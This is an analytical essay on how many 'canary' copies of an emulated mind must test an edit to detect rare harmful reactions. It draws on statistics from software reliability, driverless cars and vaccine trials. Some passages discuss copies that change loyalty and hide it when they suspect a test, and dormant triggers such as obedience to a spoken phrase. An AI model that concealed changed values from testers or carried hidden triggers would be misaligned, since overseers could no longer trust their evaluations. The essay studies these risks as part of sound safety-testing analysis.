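# Canary samples of copied minds: statistical power and representativeness

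## What is a canary copy, and what is it meant to reveal?

A copied mind is a mind that runs as software and that its operator can duplicate exactly. The standard example is a whole brain emulation, a computer model detailed enough to reproduce the behaviour of one particular human brain. No one has built one. If someone did, its operator could save the emulation's complete state at a chosen moment, including its memories and moods, and use it as a template to start as many copies as the hardware allowed. Every copy would begin with the same memories and habits, then have its own experiences.

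Instances of one AI model are the nearest existing case to copied minds, because a company starts very large numbers of them from a single saved file and can replace that file for all of them at once. How similar the two cases are is still disputed. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) say it is not obvious whether present or near-term AI systems are conscious to any degree, and they report considerable disagreement about the criteria for deciding.

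Canary copies are the few copies in a population that an operator changes first and watches for problems. The rest, called the main population, receive the change only after the operator has observed the canaries. This is a natural precaution because an operator can edit a memory or add a piece of training in every copy almost at once, which would also spread any mistake to every copy. The name comes from the birds that coal miners took underground to warn of carbon monoxide, and software engineers already use "canary" for a release that goes to a few machines before the rest.

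Unlike the canaries used in mines, a canary copy is no more delicate than those it protects. A bird succumbs to carbon monoxide well before a miner does, so one bird could protect a whole crew. A canary copy's only advantage is that it goes first, so the number of canary copies matters, as does what happens to them during the trial.

Suppose a change is due to go to one billion copies of one template, and 3,000 canaries receive it first, or three for every million copies. A billion is a reasonable figure for this subject, since *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes saved states copied billions of times to staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force. Each canary provides at least one exposure, which is one copy encountering the change in one situation for a stated time. A situation is everything apart from the template that can affect how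 a copy reacts: what it has learned since it started, its current task, who it spends time with and the messages it receives.

### What counts as a catastrophic reaction

A catastrophic reaction is one so harmful to the copy, or to those who depend on it, that an operator who foresaw it would withhold the change. Slightly slower arithmetic would not count, because the operator can discover it later and reverse the edit. How rare a catastrophic reaction must be for the operator to go ahead anyway is a separate judgment. Restoring the copy from its template does not cancel the harm, because it cannot undo what the copy did or went through in the meantime.

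A psychotic break after a memory edit is one such case. An employer might remove the memory of a sister's death because grief is slowing the work. Many other memories would still refer to the death, such as those of the funeral, the holidays that changed afterwards and the empty room. A copy that tries to reconcile them may conclude that somebody is deceiving it about its own past, and may stop trusting anyone. This example is invented, but Shulman expects that most experiments with altered emulation software would leave the copies cognitively impaired or mentally ill. He also warns that competition could force wide adoption of alterations that raise productivity but increase the risk of insanity or changed values.

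A canary copy is also meant to reveal a sudden change of loyalty. If a billion copies working for a government all read the same new report, the information alone could plausibly lead some of them to decide that the government no longer deserves their service. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) points out that humans seem to store their values as a distributed mixture of heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought. In a mind built that way, learning new facts can change values as well as beliefs. A change of loyalty is harder to observe than a breakdown, because a copy that has changed sides has a motive to hide it, especially if it suspects a test.

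Some reactions may also stay dormant until somebody provokes them. Bostrom and Shulman note that an attacker could experiment on exact copies to find psychological vulnerabilities and refine attacks, then use those attacks against an entire "copy clan". So a change might create a weakness without doing visible damage. For instance, if it made a copy obey anyone who spoke a certain phrase, the canaries would look healthy until someone spoke that phrase to one of them.

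### Proposals for testing copies

The idea of learning about many copies by experimenting on some of them goes back at least to Shulman's paper, where one of its two uses is to improve emulations. An employer subjects thousands or millions of copies of one emulation to different teaching methods, tests their performance, builds the next template from the best of them and deletes the rest. The employer tests alterations that mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes in a similar way. Because this process selects the best performers, it is badly suited to finding rare disasters. A method that improves 9,999 copies and drives one mad will still rank near the top. The copies are also divided among many treatments, so only some of them receive any given one.

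The other use is to establish trust, which is closer to the purpose of a canary. Every copy starts with the motives and loyalties of its saved state, so the employer can put some copies through psychological tests and staged situations, inspect their software directly, and draw conclusions about every other copy started from the same state. Shulman acknowledges that copies may change their values as their experiences differ. He proposes that copies consent to be deleted after a limited time, before their values can diverge, and that fresh copies of the tested state replace them. An employer could then produce any number of copies with stable and identical motivations.

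The argument assumes that a tested copy represents the untested ones, both at the moment of copying and afterward. The assumption is true at the moment of copying because all the copies come from the same file. Afterward, it holds only if nothing in a working copy's short life changes it more than the staged situations changed the tested copy. That is a large assumption, and Shulman's only support for it is his description of the testing as "exhaustive". He is also describing tests of a template as it stands, whereas a canary trial tests a change to the template. A template's long record of good service loses some of its value once somebody edits the template.

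Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, disputed the second assumption in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011). He argued that when the parts of a large system adapt to different local circumstances, their values may also evolve independently, and finding and removing the differences might be quite expensive. Frequent deletion avoids that expense but may discard useful learning, because copies that have adapted to different tasks have learned different things, and there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind that keeps it all. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than the specialist in that job. Hanson grants, however, that all the workers in some range of tasks would naturally be copies of a single, intensely trained emulation.

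He is arguing against Shulman's forecast of vast groups of self-sacrificing copies and says little about testing, but his objection matters for canaries. If experienced copies are worth keeping, employers will keep them, and the main population will consist largely of copies that have moved away from the template in different directions, quickly or slowly. A canary started fresh from the template is therefore a doubtful stand-in for a copy with ten years in a particular job, though a good one for a new copy.

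*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a future with both kinds of copy. The copies of one human original form a "clan", and the thousand most productive clans earn most of the wages. Each new copy starts with exactly the memories and mental habits of the old one, and their experiences then diverge. Most copies do a short task, often about one subjective hour long, and then end or retire, much like the brief copies in Shulman's scheme. Others have long careers, and the older ones serve as something like informal canaries, since younger copies in the same jobs can watch them to get a good picture of how their own lives will go. Clans can also coach their members using statistics from similar copies, though Hanson notes that work teams may develop unique cultures, which limits the usefulness of this advice.

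That reservation is about whether the canaries are representative, meaning that their mix of situations and dispositions matches that of the main population in whatever affects the reaction. A shared template guarantees a match in only one respect. Although the coach's statistics come from copies of the same person, they can still mislead a member whose team has habits that none of those copies encountered.

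*AGI and Lock-in* contains the closest description of a canary trial. In it, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman ask how an institution staffed by artificial minds could keep its goals unchanged for millions of years. They suggest that when many copies need to absorb important information, the institution could expose some of them to it first and test whether their goals have changed. It could start with tests that need few resources and use more severe ones as grounds for suspicion grew. For an emulated human, testers could hold many thousands of conversations, each with a different partner, some under stress and some under the influence of drugs. Some simulations could last for years. Finnveden et al. think this procedure alone should give an excellent understanding of the person's goals and behaviour.

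They also acknowledge that testers cannot feasibly generate every input. Some inputs take too long to play out, and others are easy to recognise but hard to produce, such as the two prime factors of an enormous number. A copy disposed to behave badly only on such an input would pass every test the institution could run. They suggest supervising a copy whenever such an unprecedented input appears, and inspecting its internal workings as well as its behaviour.

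None of these texts calculates how many copies a test needs. "Many thousands of conversations" and Shulman's "thousands or millions of copies" are only orders of magnitude, and neither comes with an estimate of how rare a failure that many copies would reveal, or how reliably. Hanson's reply and his chapter summaries of *The Age of Em* contain no figures. No published work appears to calculate the sample size for copied minds, so the methods have to come from fields that already count rare failures in people, machines and programs.

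Even if copies are easy to make, using many canaries takes computing time and may harm the canaries themselves. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that frequent resets and some kinds of testing would raise severe ethical problems if anyone applied them to human minds. If the canaries are human minds, each additional one is another individual who may suffer the breakdown that the trial is meant to detect.

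### Three patterns of reaction

How much the 3,000 canaries can reveal depends on how a reaction is distributed across the copies. The edit that removes the sister's death could go wrong in at least three ways.

A change to a mind could make nearly every copy break down during an ordinary working day. One canary would probably be enough to show this, and the operator would hardly need statistics. If Shulman is right that most alterations of a mind do damage, many bad changes will be this crude, and catching them is reason enough to run a canary trial.

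In a scattered reaction, a small share of the copies breaks down, each independently of the others. This requires some source of individual difference, because exact copies with identical inputs and no random element in their software would all do the same thing. The source might be random numbers in the simulation of the neurons, or an interruption at a bad moment while the copy is getting used to the edit. If one copy in a hundred thousand reacts, about ten thousand of the billion will break down, and whether any of them is a canary is a matter of luck. The operator can improve the odds by exposing more canaries.

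The remaining possibility is a shared reaction, in which nearly all copies break down, but only under a particular condition. Suppose the edited copies work normally until they see a photograph of the sister. If the trial office contains no such photograph, all 3,000 canaries pass. Some months later the employer gives the main population access to the old family albums, and a billion copies break down in an afternoon. Testing a single canary with the photograph on its desk would have revealed the problem, but testing three million in the original office would not.

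*AGI and Lock-in* makes a related distinction between random and systematic failures. If a change of values is effectively random, the institution can ask many systems with slightly different backgrounds to judge the same question independently, then follow the majority. Other inputs may cause the systems to behave badly systematically, and a vote helps little in those cases because most of the systems make the same mistake.

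It can be hard to tell the scattered pattern from the shared one by counting breakdowns alone. If each copy comes across the photograph by accident, perhaps once in many years, the breakdowns happen one at a time and in no particular order. An operator who only counts them will conclude that a small fraction of copies is unlucky and that the fraction will stay small. But if all the copies see the photograph on the same day, far more of them will break down at once.

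## How many copies must be exposed to see a rare reaction at least once?

Counting canaries is most useful against a scattered reaction, where copies react independently. Suppose that every exposure carries the same chance p of a reaction. One canary then stays well with probability 1 − p. Independent probabilities multiply, so two canaries both stay well with probability (1 − p)², and n canaries all stay well with probability (1 − p)^n. In every other case at least one of them reacts. The detection probability, which statisticians call the power of the trial, is therefore

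1 − (1 − p)^n.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses the same expression for the chance that a program fails at least once in n inputs. The expression holds only if the exposures are independent and the probability of a reaction, p, is the same for each. Copies of one mind may well violate independence, and n canaries would then provide less information than n independent observations. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) addresses this problem for software.

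The number of canaries n that gives a 95% chance of at least one reaction satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For small p, n is very close to 3/p, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p.

| True reaction rate | Canaries needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance that 3,000 canaries show it | Reactions expected among a billion copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | almost 100% | 10 million |
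| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 95% | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 26% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 0.3% | 1,000 |

A reaction that is ten times rarer requires ten times as many canaries. The choice of 95% matters much less, since a 99% chance of seeing the reaction requires about 4.6/p canaries and an 80% chance about 1.6/p. If a reaction occurs in one copy in a thousand, a sample of a thousand canaries has a 37% chance of including no cases.

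The 3,000 canaries in the example are about the right number for detecting a reaction that affects 1 in 1,000 copies, but far too few for anything much rarer. If an edit breaks 1 copy in 100,000, a trial of this size will show no broken copies 97% of the time.

These figures also assume that the operator notices every reaction. If observers recognise only a share s of the reactions, the detection rate per canary is sp rather than p. If half of the copies that change sides hide it, the operator needs about 6,000 canaries instead of 3,000, and if all of them hide it, no number of canaries will reveal the change.

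### What a clean trial rules out

If none of the n canaries reacts, the operator can calculate an upper bound on the reaction rate p. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the zero-event bound at 95% confidence. At any higher rate, a trial with no reactions would happen less than 5% of the time. The bound is close to 3/n, an approximation doctors know as the rule of three.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the 3/n rule to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications in their series of keyhole operations. They restrict it to series of more than 30 patients. With ten patients, the exact bound is 26% and 3/n gives 30%, but by 3,000 patients the two are practically identical.

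Power and the zero-event bound are easy to confuse because they come from the same equation. The operator can calculate power from the plan before starting any canaries, and the result doesn't change it, whereas the bound holds only if no canary reacts. If one of the 3,000 canaries breaks down, the trial has detected the reaction, but the upper limit on the reaction's rate is now about 4.7/n, or 1 in 630, instead of 1 in 1,000.

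Neither figure is a 95% probability that the edit is safe. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95% confidence in a bound means a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of a record without failures. An operator who tests a hundred edits, each of which breaks one copy in a thousand, will on average see five of them pass, and each of those five would go on to break a million copies.

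A million breakdowns among a billion copies is a worst case rather than a forecast, based on the bound of 1 in 1,000 from 3,000 clean canaries. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson object that the rule of three gives only this worst case, while a hospital comparing two procedures wants a best guess. They propose 2/(5n), an approximation to the estimate that keeps the largest expected error as small as possible. For 3,000 canaries this gives 1 in 7,500, or about 133,000 breakdowns among a billion copies, though the true number could still be zero.

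With a billion copies waiting for the edit, keeping the worst case below one expected breakdown requires an upper bound on the breakdown rate of less than one in a billion. After n canaries with no breakdowns, that bound is 3/n, so the test would need about three billion canaries, three times the number of copies to protect. Fewer are needed if the canaries come from the billion, because each one leaves one fewer copy at risk. After 750 million clean canaries, the bound implies at most one expected breakdown among the remaining 250 million copies. By then, however, the trial has already put at risk three quarters of the copies it was meant to protect.

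### Predicting the main population

The operator may care more about the chance that no copy in the main population breaks down than about a bound on the rate. To calculate that chance, the operator needs a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each rate was before the trial. The operator then uses Bayes' theorem to give more weight to the rates under which the trial's result was more probable.

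A common starting point is the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. The forecast then follows from a simple picture. Give each copy a random number between 0 and 1 for its hardiness, and let a copy react if its number is below a threshold p. Under the uniform prior, the threshold is a random number of the same kind. A clean trial means that the threshold is the lowest of n + 1 random numbers, which has probability 1/(n + 1). For another m copies to stay well too, it must be the lowest of n + m + 1, which has probability 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing one by the other gives the chance that the next m exposures are clean after n clean ones:

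(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

After 3,000 clean canaries, the chance that the next copy will also be clean is 3,001/3,002. The chance that the next 3,000 copies will all be clean is about one half, as it is whenever a large clean sample is followed by an equal number of new copies. For the next billion copies, the chance is about 3 in a million, and the expected number of breakdowns is about 333,000.

That forecast is too pessimistic for most edits because the uniform prior is implausible. It implies an even chance, before the trial, that the edit breaks more than half of all copies. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) make this objection in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. In their example, a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, while the old agent caused one in 0.15% of patients. The rule of three gives the new agent an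 upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the old rate. But if a doctor expects the new agent to resemble the old one, and is 95% sure that its rate is below 0.75%, the same data lower the limit to 0.11%. Other priors meant to express ignorance give limits from almost zero to 1.8%. The choice of prior determines the answer here because the data contain no reactions, and it would hardly matter if they contained many.

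The effect is even stronger if the operator thinks the edit may be harmless, with p exactly zero. If the operator initially gives this a 90% probability, the result depends on how they spread the other 10% across nonzero values of p.

If the 10% belief that the edit is harmful is spread uniformly over all reaction rates, a harmful edit had only a 1 in 3,001 chance of passing the trial. A harmless edit was certain to pass, so the pass raises belief in harmlessness from 0.90 to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1/3,001), or about 0.99996. If the whole 10% is instead placed on a rate of 1 in a million, a harmful edit had a 99.7% chance of passing. The pass is then almost no evidence against harm, and belief in harmlessness rises only to 0.9003.

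Both calculations use the same 3,000 canaries. Under the uniform prior, the operator can release the edit with about one chance in 27,000 of being wrong that it is harmless. If the suspected rate is 1 in a million, there remains a one-in-ten chance of roughly a thousand breakdowns. A trial can only shift belief between rates that would have produced different results. The uniform prior puts 99.9% of its weight on rates above 1 in 1,000, and 3,000 canaries would very probably have exposed any of those. The near-certainty therefore comes mostly from assuming that a harmful edit would cause harm often. An operator who worries about a rate of 1 in a million would need about 2.4 million canaries with no reaction to raise their confidence that the edit is harmless from 90% to 99%.

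The 90% could come from the record of earlier edits. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight harmless edits in a row would thus justify 90%. But an edit should count as harmless only if it has gone to a whole population, not just a few thousand canaries. The new edit must also resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that software engineers have no convincing measure of similarity between products. Editors of minds would probably not have a better one. For example, removing the memory of a funeral and removing the memory of a sister's death could be the same kind of edit or two very different kinds.

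A pessimistic figure can also be the less cautious choice. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a trial screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Applying the rule of three to the false alarms gives a high false-alarm rate, and therefore only a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Using an estimate based on medical advice, Winkler and colleagues put the chance at 5.3%. The same could happen with a loyalty test that has never wrongly flagged a loyal copy. If the operator assumes the highest false-alarm rate compatible with that record, the first positive result will seem less serious than it is.

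### Many copies or much time

So far we have counted each canary as one exposure, ignoring how long the exposure lasts. For software that runs continuously, engineers count hours without failure, and the same arithmetic limits how reliable they can show the software to be.

Littlewood and Strigini wrote about systems with very strict requirements, such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for civil airliners. Even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the engineer had no prior preference among failure rates, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). This is the continuous version of the formula for canaries. To have a 50% chance of a billion more hours without failure, the program must already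 have run for a billion hours without failing, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine.

A strong prior belief can make up for too few hours of testing, but then the test contributes very little. Littlewood and Strigini work out what an engineer would have to believe beforehand to give a program even odds of running a million hours without failure after a failure-free test of only a thousand. Before the test, the engineer in one of their solutions already gives the program a 46% chance of running a million hours without failure. A thousand failure-free hours raise that chance to 50%.

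Butler and Finelli reach a similar limit by asking how long a test would take to produce one failure. A system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions has an average time to failure of ten billion hours. One specimen would take over a million years to fail, and 10,000 specimens tested together would still take 114 years. They add that such equipment is so expensive that engineers can rarely afford more than ten specimens.

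Copied minds would remove that expense. A million copies could provide ten billion hours in a little over a year, and a billion copies could do so in ten hours. But easy copying also increases the number at risk. A rate of one failure per billion hours, a demanding standard for an airliner, would mean a failure every hour among a billion copies. The 3,000 canaries, watched for a full day, accumulate as much experience as that larger population gets in about a quarter of a second. The old limits therefore still apply unless the trial is large compared with the use that follows.

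Driverless cars raise the same question, with miles in place of hours. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) estimated that demonstrating their safety would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. The smallest figure follows from the rule of three. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, so showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars are at least as safe takes 275 million miles without a fatality. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016) estimated that 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover that distance, while 10,000 cars would need six weeks. Engineers still regard this approach as inadequate on its own. For example, *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating the performance of safety-relevant software, starts from the premise that counting miles is impractical for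 rare catastrophes.

Using more cars in place of more weeks is valid only if the hazard is constant, meaning that the risk in the next hour is the same no matter how long the car has been running. Driving ten thousand cars for six weeks can reveal accidents that might happen on any day, but not the failure of a part that wears out in its fifth year.

If the hazard is constant, watching 3,000 canaries for one day gives as much information as watching one for 3,000 days, because the chance of seeing no reaction depends only on the total observation time. The risk might instead grow in proportion to the time since the edit, as the copy encounters more facts that don't fit its altered memory. In that case, the single copy's total risk of reacting over 3,000 days is 3,000 times the group's total risk in one day, and the short trial will miss almost all reactions. If the risk is highest at the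 start and falls with the square root of the elapsed time, the group's total risk is about 55 times the single copy's, so the group is the better choice. An operator who doesn't know which pattern applies needs many canaries and a long trial. Butler and Finelli note that a changing failure rate makes the problem harder, since the tester has to estimate a curve instead of a single number.

Running the canaries faster than ordinary copies would shorten the wait. Butler and Finelli consider this for programs that receive few inputs. If a program handles one input a day in service and the tester can run each in a tenth of a second, a test that would take one specimen more than a million years at the normal rate takes 1.3 years. They warn that someone also has to judge whether each output was correct, which often takes longer than producing it. For a mind, that could be the main obstacle, because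 a psychologist could not interview a sped-up patient any faster unless the psychologist was also a fast copy.

A clean record also applies only to the version of the edit that was tested. If a canary breaks down and the operator repairs the edit, the repair may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the repaired version for a long time without failure. Repairs also bring diminishing returns, since common faults show up early and rare ones remain. In tests they describe of a command and control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

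### Using prior knowledge without inventing it

Ignoring prior knowledge makes the required number of canaries impractical, but a complete prior distribution is likely to include assumptions that nobody can defend. Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to avoid both problems. The operator states only the part of the prior that evidence supports, for example "90% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000". Infinitely many complete priors are consistent with that statement, and the operator adopts the least favourable conclusion that any of them gives.

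Zhao and colleagues proved what the least favourable prior looks like when the claim is that the failure rate is below some bound b. Let θ be the prior confidence that the rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, which is stricter than b. If there have been no failures, the worst case puts all of θ exactly at ε and all the remaining belief at b, where the system just fails to satisfy the claim. After n clean trials, confidence in the claim is at least

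θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

This is the same pessimism as putting 10% of the belief on a rate of 1 in a million, except that the method now determines the rate. For driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues set the goal at a hundred times safer than human drivers. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that a car meets this goal needs 69 million fatality-free miles to become 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million, well above the 275 million from the rule of three. The comparison is rough, because the confidence here is the probability that the car is safe enough, whereas the rule of three limits how often an unsafe car would pass.

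If the goal is a breakdown rate of 1 in 100,000 and we start out 90% confident that the edit meets it, 755 clean canaries are enough for 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, compared with 2,995 under the rule of three. With only 10% prior confidence, about 5,200 are needed. With 90% prior confidence and all 3,000 canaries clean, the upper bound on the rate is about 1 in 3,900, which still allows about 260,000 breakdowns in the main population.

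The method can't support a breakdown rate below the operator's goal, no matter how many canaries are exposed without a breakdown. If the operator has no evidence for a rate better than 1 in 100,000 beforehand, even a trillion clean exposures won't support one. To claim less than one expected breakdown in a billion, the operator needs a goal stricter than one in a billion and some prior evidence of having met it. With a goal of 1 in 100 billion and 90% prior confidence of having met it, the claim still requires about 755 million clean canaries. That is a quarter of the original three billion, but still too many for a practical trial.

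A single failure greatly increases the amount of testing needed. For a bound of 4.12 fatalities per billion miles, the formula requires about 186 million fatality-free miles from an assessor with 90% prior confidence. If there has been one fatality, Zhao and colleagues put the requirement at 3.88 billion miles. The worst case now assumes that a car that meets the goal would be almost perfect, so even one fatality is strong evidence that this car does not meet it. Similarly, an operator who dismisses one broken canary as bad luck should expect to need many more clean ones.

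The method also depends on the quality of its records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied records that contain the number of failures but not their type, such as whether a safety monitor braked for no reason or failed to brake when it should have. They found that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from such records even when they try to use them conservatively. This is a reason to record what happened to each canary copy and in what situation, not just a total. The situation matters because a clean record loses some of its value when situations change, even with methods like the one in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), which carries over part of the evidence.

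### Letting exposure grow with the clean record

If no feasible trial can support releasing an edit to a billion copies, the operator can release it in stages, with each stage depending on the results of earlier ones. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives a mathematical basis for this common practice. It considers driverless cars, which nobody can show to be as safe as a good human driver before they are widely used. Bishop and colleagues therefore pursue a more modest goal, confidence that accidents are unlikely in the early phases of operation. Salako and Muhammad summarise the method as using conservative Bayesian inference to find a lower limit on the chance of failure-free operation over a limited future period, the "confidence horizon". As failure-free operation accumulates, the operator can justify more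 of it.

Clean canaries support a more reliable forecast over a limited horizon. Suppose the operator is 90% sure that the edit is perfectly harmless and makes no assumption about the other 10%, so the forecast uses the harmful rate that gives the lowest chance of a clean result. After 3,000 clean canaries, the chance that the next 300 exposures are clean is at least 99.6%. For the next 3,000 it is at least 97.4%, and for the next billion it is barely above the operator's initial 90%. A rate high enough to cause harm among the next 300 copies would probably have caused harm among the canaries already. A rate of 1 in 10 million would almost certainly cause no failures among 3,000 canaries, but it would break about a hundred copies in a billion.

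With this prior, the lower limit on the chance that the next stage is clean depends only on the size of that stage relative to the number of copies already exposed without a reaction. An operator who doubles the total number of exposed copies at each stage can go from 3,000 to a billion in 19 stages, and each stage has at least a 97.4% chance of being clean if all the earlier ones were. Increasing the total by a tenth at each stage raises that lower limit to 99.6% but takes 134 stages.

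Releasing an edit in stages reduces the number of copies that suffer if the edit is bad, though it doesn't make the edit itself safer. If the true rate of breakdown is 1 in a million, releasing the edit to all of a billion copies at once would break about a thousand of them. If each stage instead doubles the number of copies exposed, there is a 95% chance that the first breakdown comes within about three million exposures, and the operator can stop after a few breakdowns.

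The first canaries do not benefit from this, because they receive the edit before any record exists. The case for exposing them has to rest on something else, such as an understanding of how the edit works or the results of similar edits. If the canaries are people, a low average risk across the whole programme does little to justify the risk to those exposed first.

Each stage must also last long enough for a reaction to appear. Suppose an edited copy takes a month to notice that its memories do not fit together, and the operator allows one day per stage. The edit will then reach all billion copies on the nineteenth day, after 19 stages with no reaction, and the first canary will break down about a week and a half later.

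## What have drug and vaccine trials learned about sample size?

Drug regulators have to decide how many people should take a new medicine, and for how long, before a company may sell it. In the 1990s, European, Japanese and American regulators agreed on an answer through the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH). It appears in the European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995), and the agency's *ICH E1 Population exposure* web page still lists it as the current version. The guideline covers drugs taken for more than six months to treat conditions that are not life-threatening.

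It expects about 1,500 people to take the drug in total. Of these, 300 to 600 should take it for six months and 100 for at least a year. The last column of this table applies the formula for canaries to those numbers.

| Length of treatment | People treated | Rarest reaction with a 95% chance of appearing at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Any length, including short trials | about 1,500 | 1 in 500 |
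| Six months | 300 to 600 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 |
| One year | 100 | 1 in 34 |

The regulators said they did not expect trials of this size to describe reactions that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. A reaction that affects 1 in 10,000 has only a 14% chance of appearing at least once among 1,500 people.

The numbers shrink as the treatment gets longer because most adverse reactions to drugs seem to begin, and to be most frequent, in the first few months. This pattern may not hold for copied minds, and the guideline acknowledges that the information is incomplete even for drugs. An operator who kept the same proportions for 3,000 canaries would watch 600 to 1,200 of them for six months and 200 for a year. If reactions to an edited memory mostly come late in the year, only those 200 would be watched long enough to show most of them. If none of the 200 broke down, the upper bound on the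 rate would be 1.5%, or 15 million copies in a billion.

The guideline calls for more people when animal studies or related drugs point to late harm, or when the drug might add to a harm that is already common. It also calls for more when the benefit is small or reaches only some of those treated, as with preventive treatment of healthy people.

### When the harm also occurs without the vaccine

Rotavirus is the most common cause of severe gastroenteritis in infants and young children. The United States licensed its first vaccine against it, RotaShield, in 1998. *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), summarises 27 earlier trials of several candidate rotavirus vaccines, in which 10,054 infants received a vaccine and 4,633 served as controls. Five vaccinated infants and one control developed intussusception, in which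 one segment of the bowel slides into the next.

Six cases were too few to show whether the vaccine was harmful. About 68% of the infants had received a vaccine, so by chance alone about four of the six cases would occur among them, and five did. A bulletin from the State of Oregon reports a p-value of 0.67 for the difference, meaning that a harmless vaccine would produce a split at least this unusual about two times in three.

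After licensing, reports of intussusception came in, and by October 1999 the CDC had withdrawn its recommendation of the vaccine. The CDC later estimated that the vaccine caused one or two additional cases for every 10,000 vaccinated infants. At that rate, there was a 63% to 87% chance that the trials included at least one case caused by the vaccine, but they were too small to distinguish the added risk from chance. Even now, nobody can tell which of the five cases, if any, were due to a vaccine. Three came six or seven days after a dose, which is consistent with a vaccine having caused them. But all five followed a second or third dose, and later investigations found no increase in risk after the third.

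A background rate is the rate at which a harm occurs without the change under test. For intussusception, it is between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 3,000 infants before their first birthday. The formulas for canaries assumed a background rate of zero, so a single breakdown was enough to reveal a problem. That assumption is doubtful for minds, since a copy can break down from overwork or loneliness even if no one has edited its memory.

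If the harm has a background rate, the operator needs a control group that goes without the change, and the trial has to compare two rates. Suppose that 1 unedited copy in 10,000 breaks down in a month and that the edit raises this to 2 in 10,000. The operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, in either direction, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The usual approximation for the number of copies needed in each group is

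n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, because chance alone moves a result more than 1.96 standard errors from zero only 5% of the time. The 0.84 adds the margin needed to raise the power to 80%. The squared sum is 7.84, the term in square brackets is almost exactly 0.0003, and the squared difference between the rates is 0.00000001. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives about 235,000 copies in each group.

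With no background rate, about 16,000 canaries would have an 80% chance of showing a reaction that affects 1 in 10,000. With the background rate, the trial needs nearly 15 times as many edited copies, plus an equal number of unedited ones, because the formula for sample size divides by the square of the difference between the two groups' rates. If the added harm is ten times smaller and the background stays the same, the trial must be more than fifty times larger. Without a background, it would only have to be ten times larger.

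RotaShield's extra risk was harder to detect because the background rate was higher. If that rate was 4 in 10,000 over the first year, an extra 1 in 10,000 is an increase of only a quarter, and detecting it would take about 700,000 infants in each group.

Counting only the cases that occur soon after vaccination can reduce that number considerably. Relias Media's *A New Rotavirus Vaccine* places the increased risk 3 to 14 days after the first dose and 3 to 7 days after the second. If background cases were spread evenly over the year, only about 1.3 per 100,000 infants would occur in a given twelve-day period. One extra case per 10,000 infants in that period would multiply the rate more than eightfold, and about 100,000 infants per group would be enough to detect it. But investigators have to know which days to count, and for RotaShield they learned this from cases after its release.

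### Harms found after approval

The makers of the next rotavirus vaccines therefore ran trials large enough to study intussusception. *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006) reports the trial of one of them, RotaTeq. The trial followed 34,035 vaccinated infants and 34,003 who received a placebo. Within 42 days of a dose, six infants in the vaccine group and five in the placebo group had intussusception. Over the year after the first dose, the counts were 12 and 15.

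A vaccine as harmful as RotaShield would have caused about three to seven extra cases in a group of that size. The result is good evidence against seven extra cases but weak evidence against three, because with five background cases and three or four extra ones, the expected total is between eight and nine, and six or fewer would occur about a quarter of the time.

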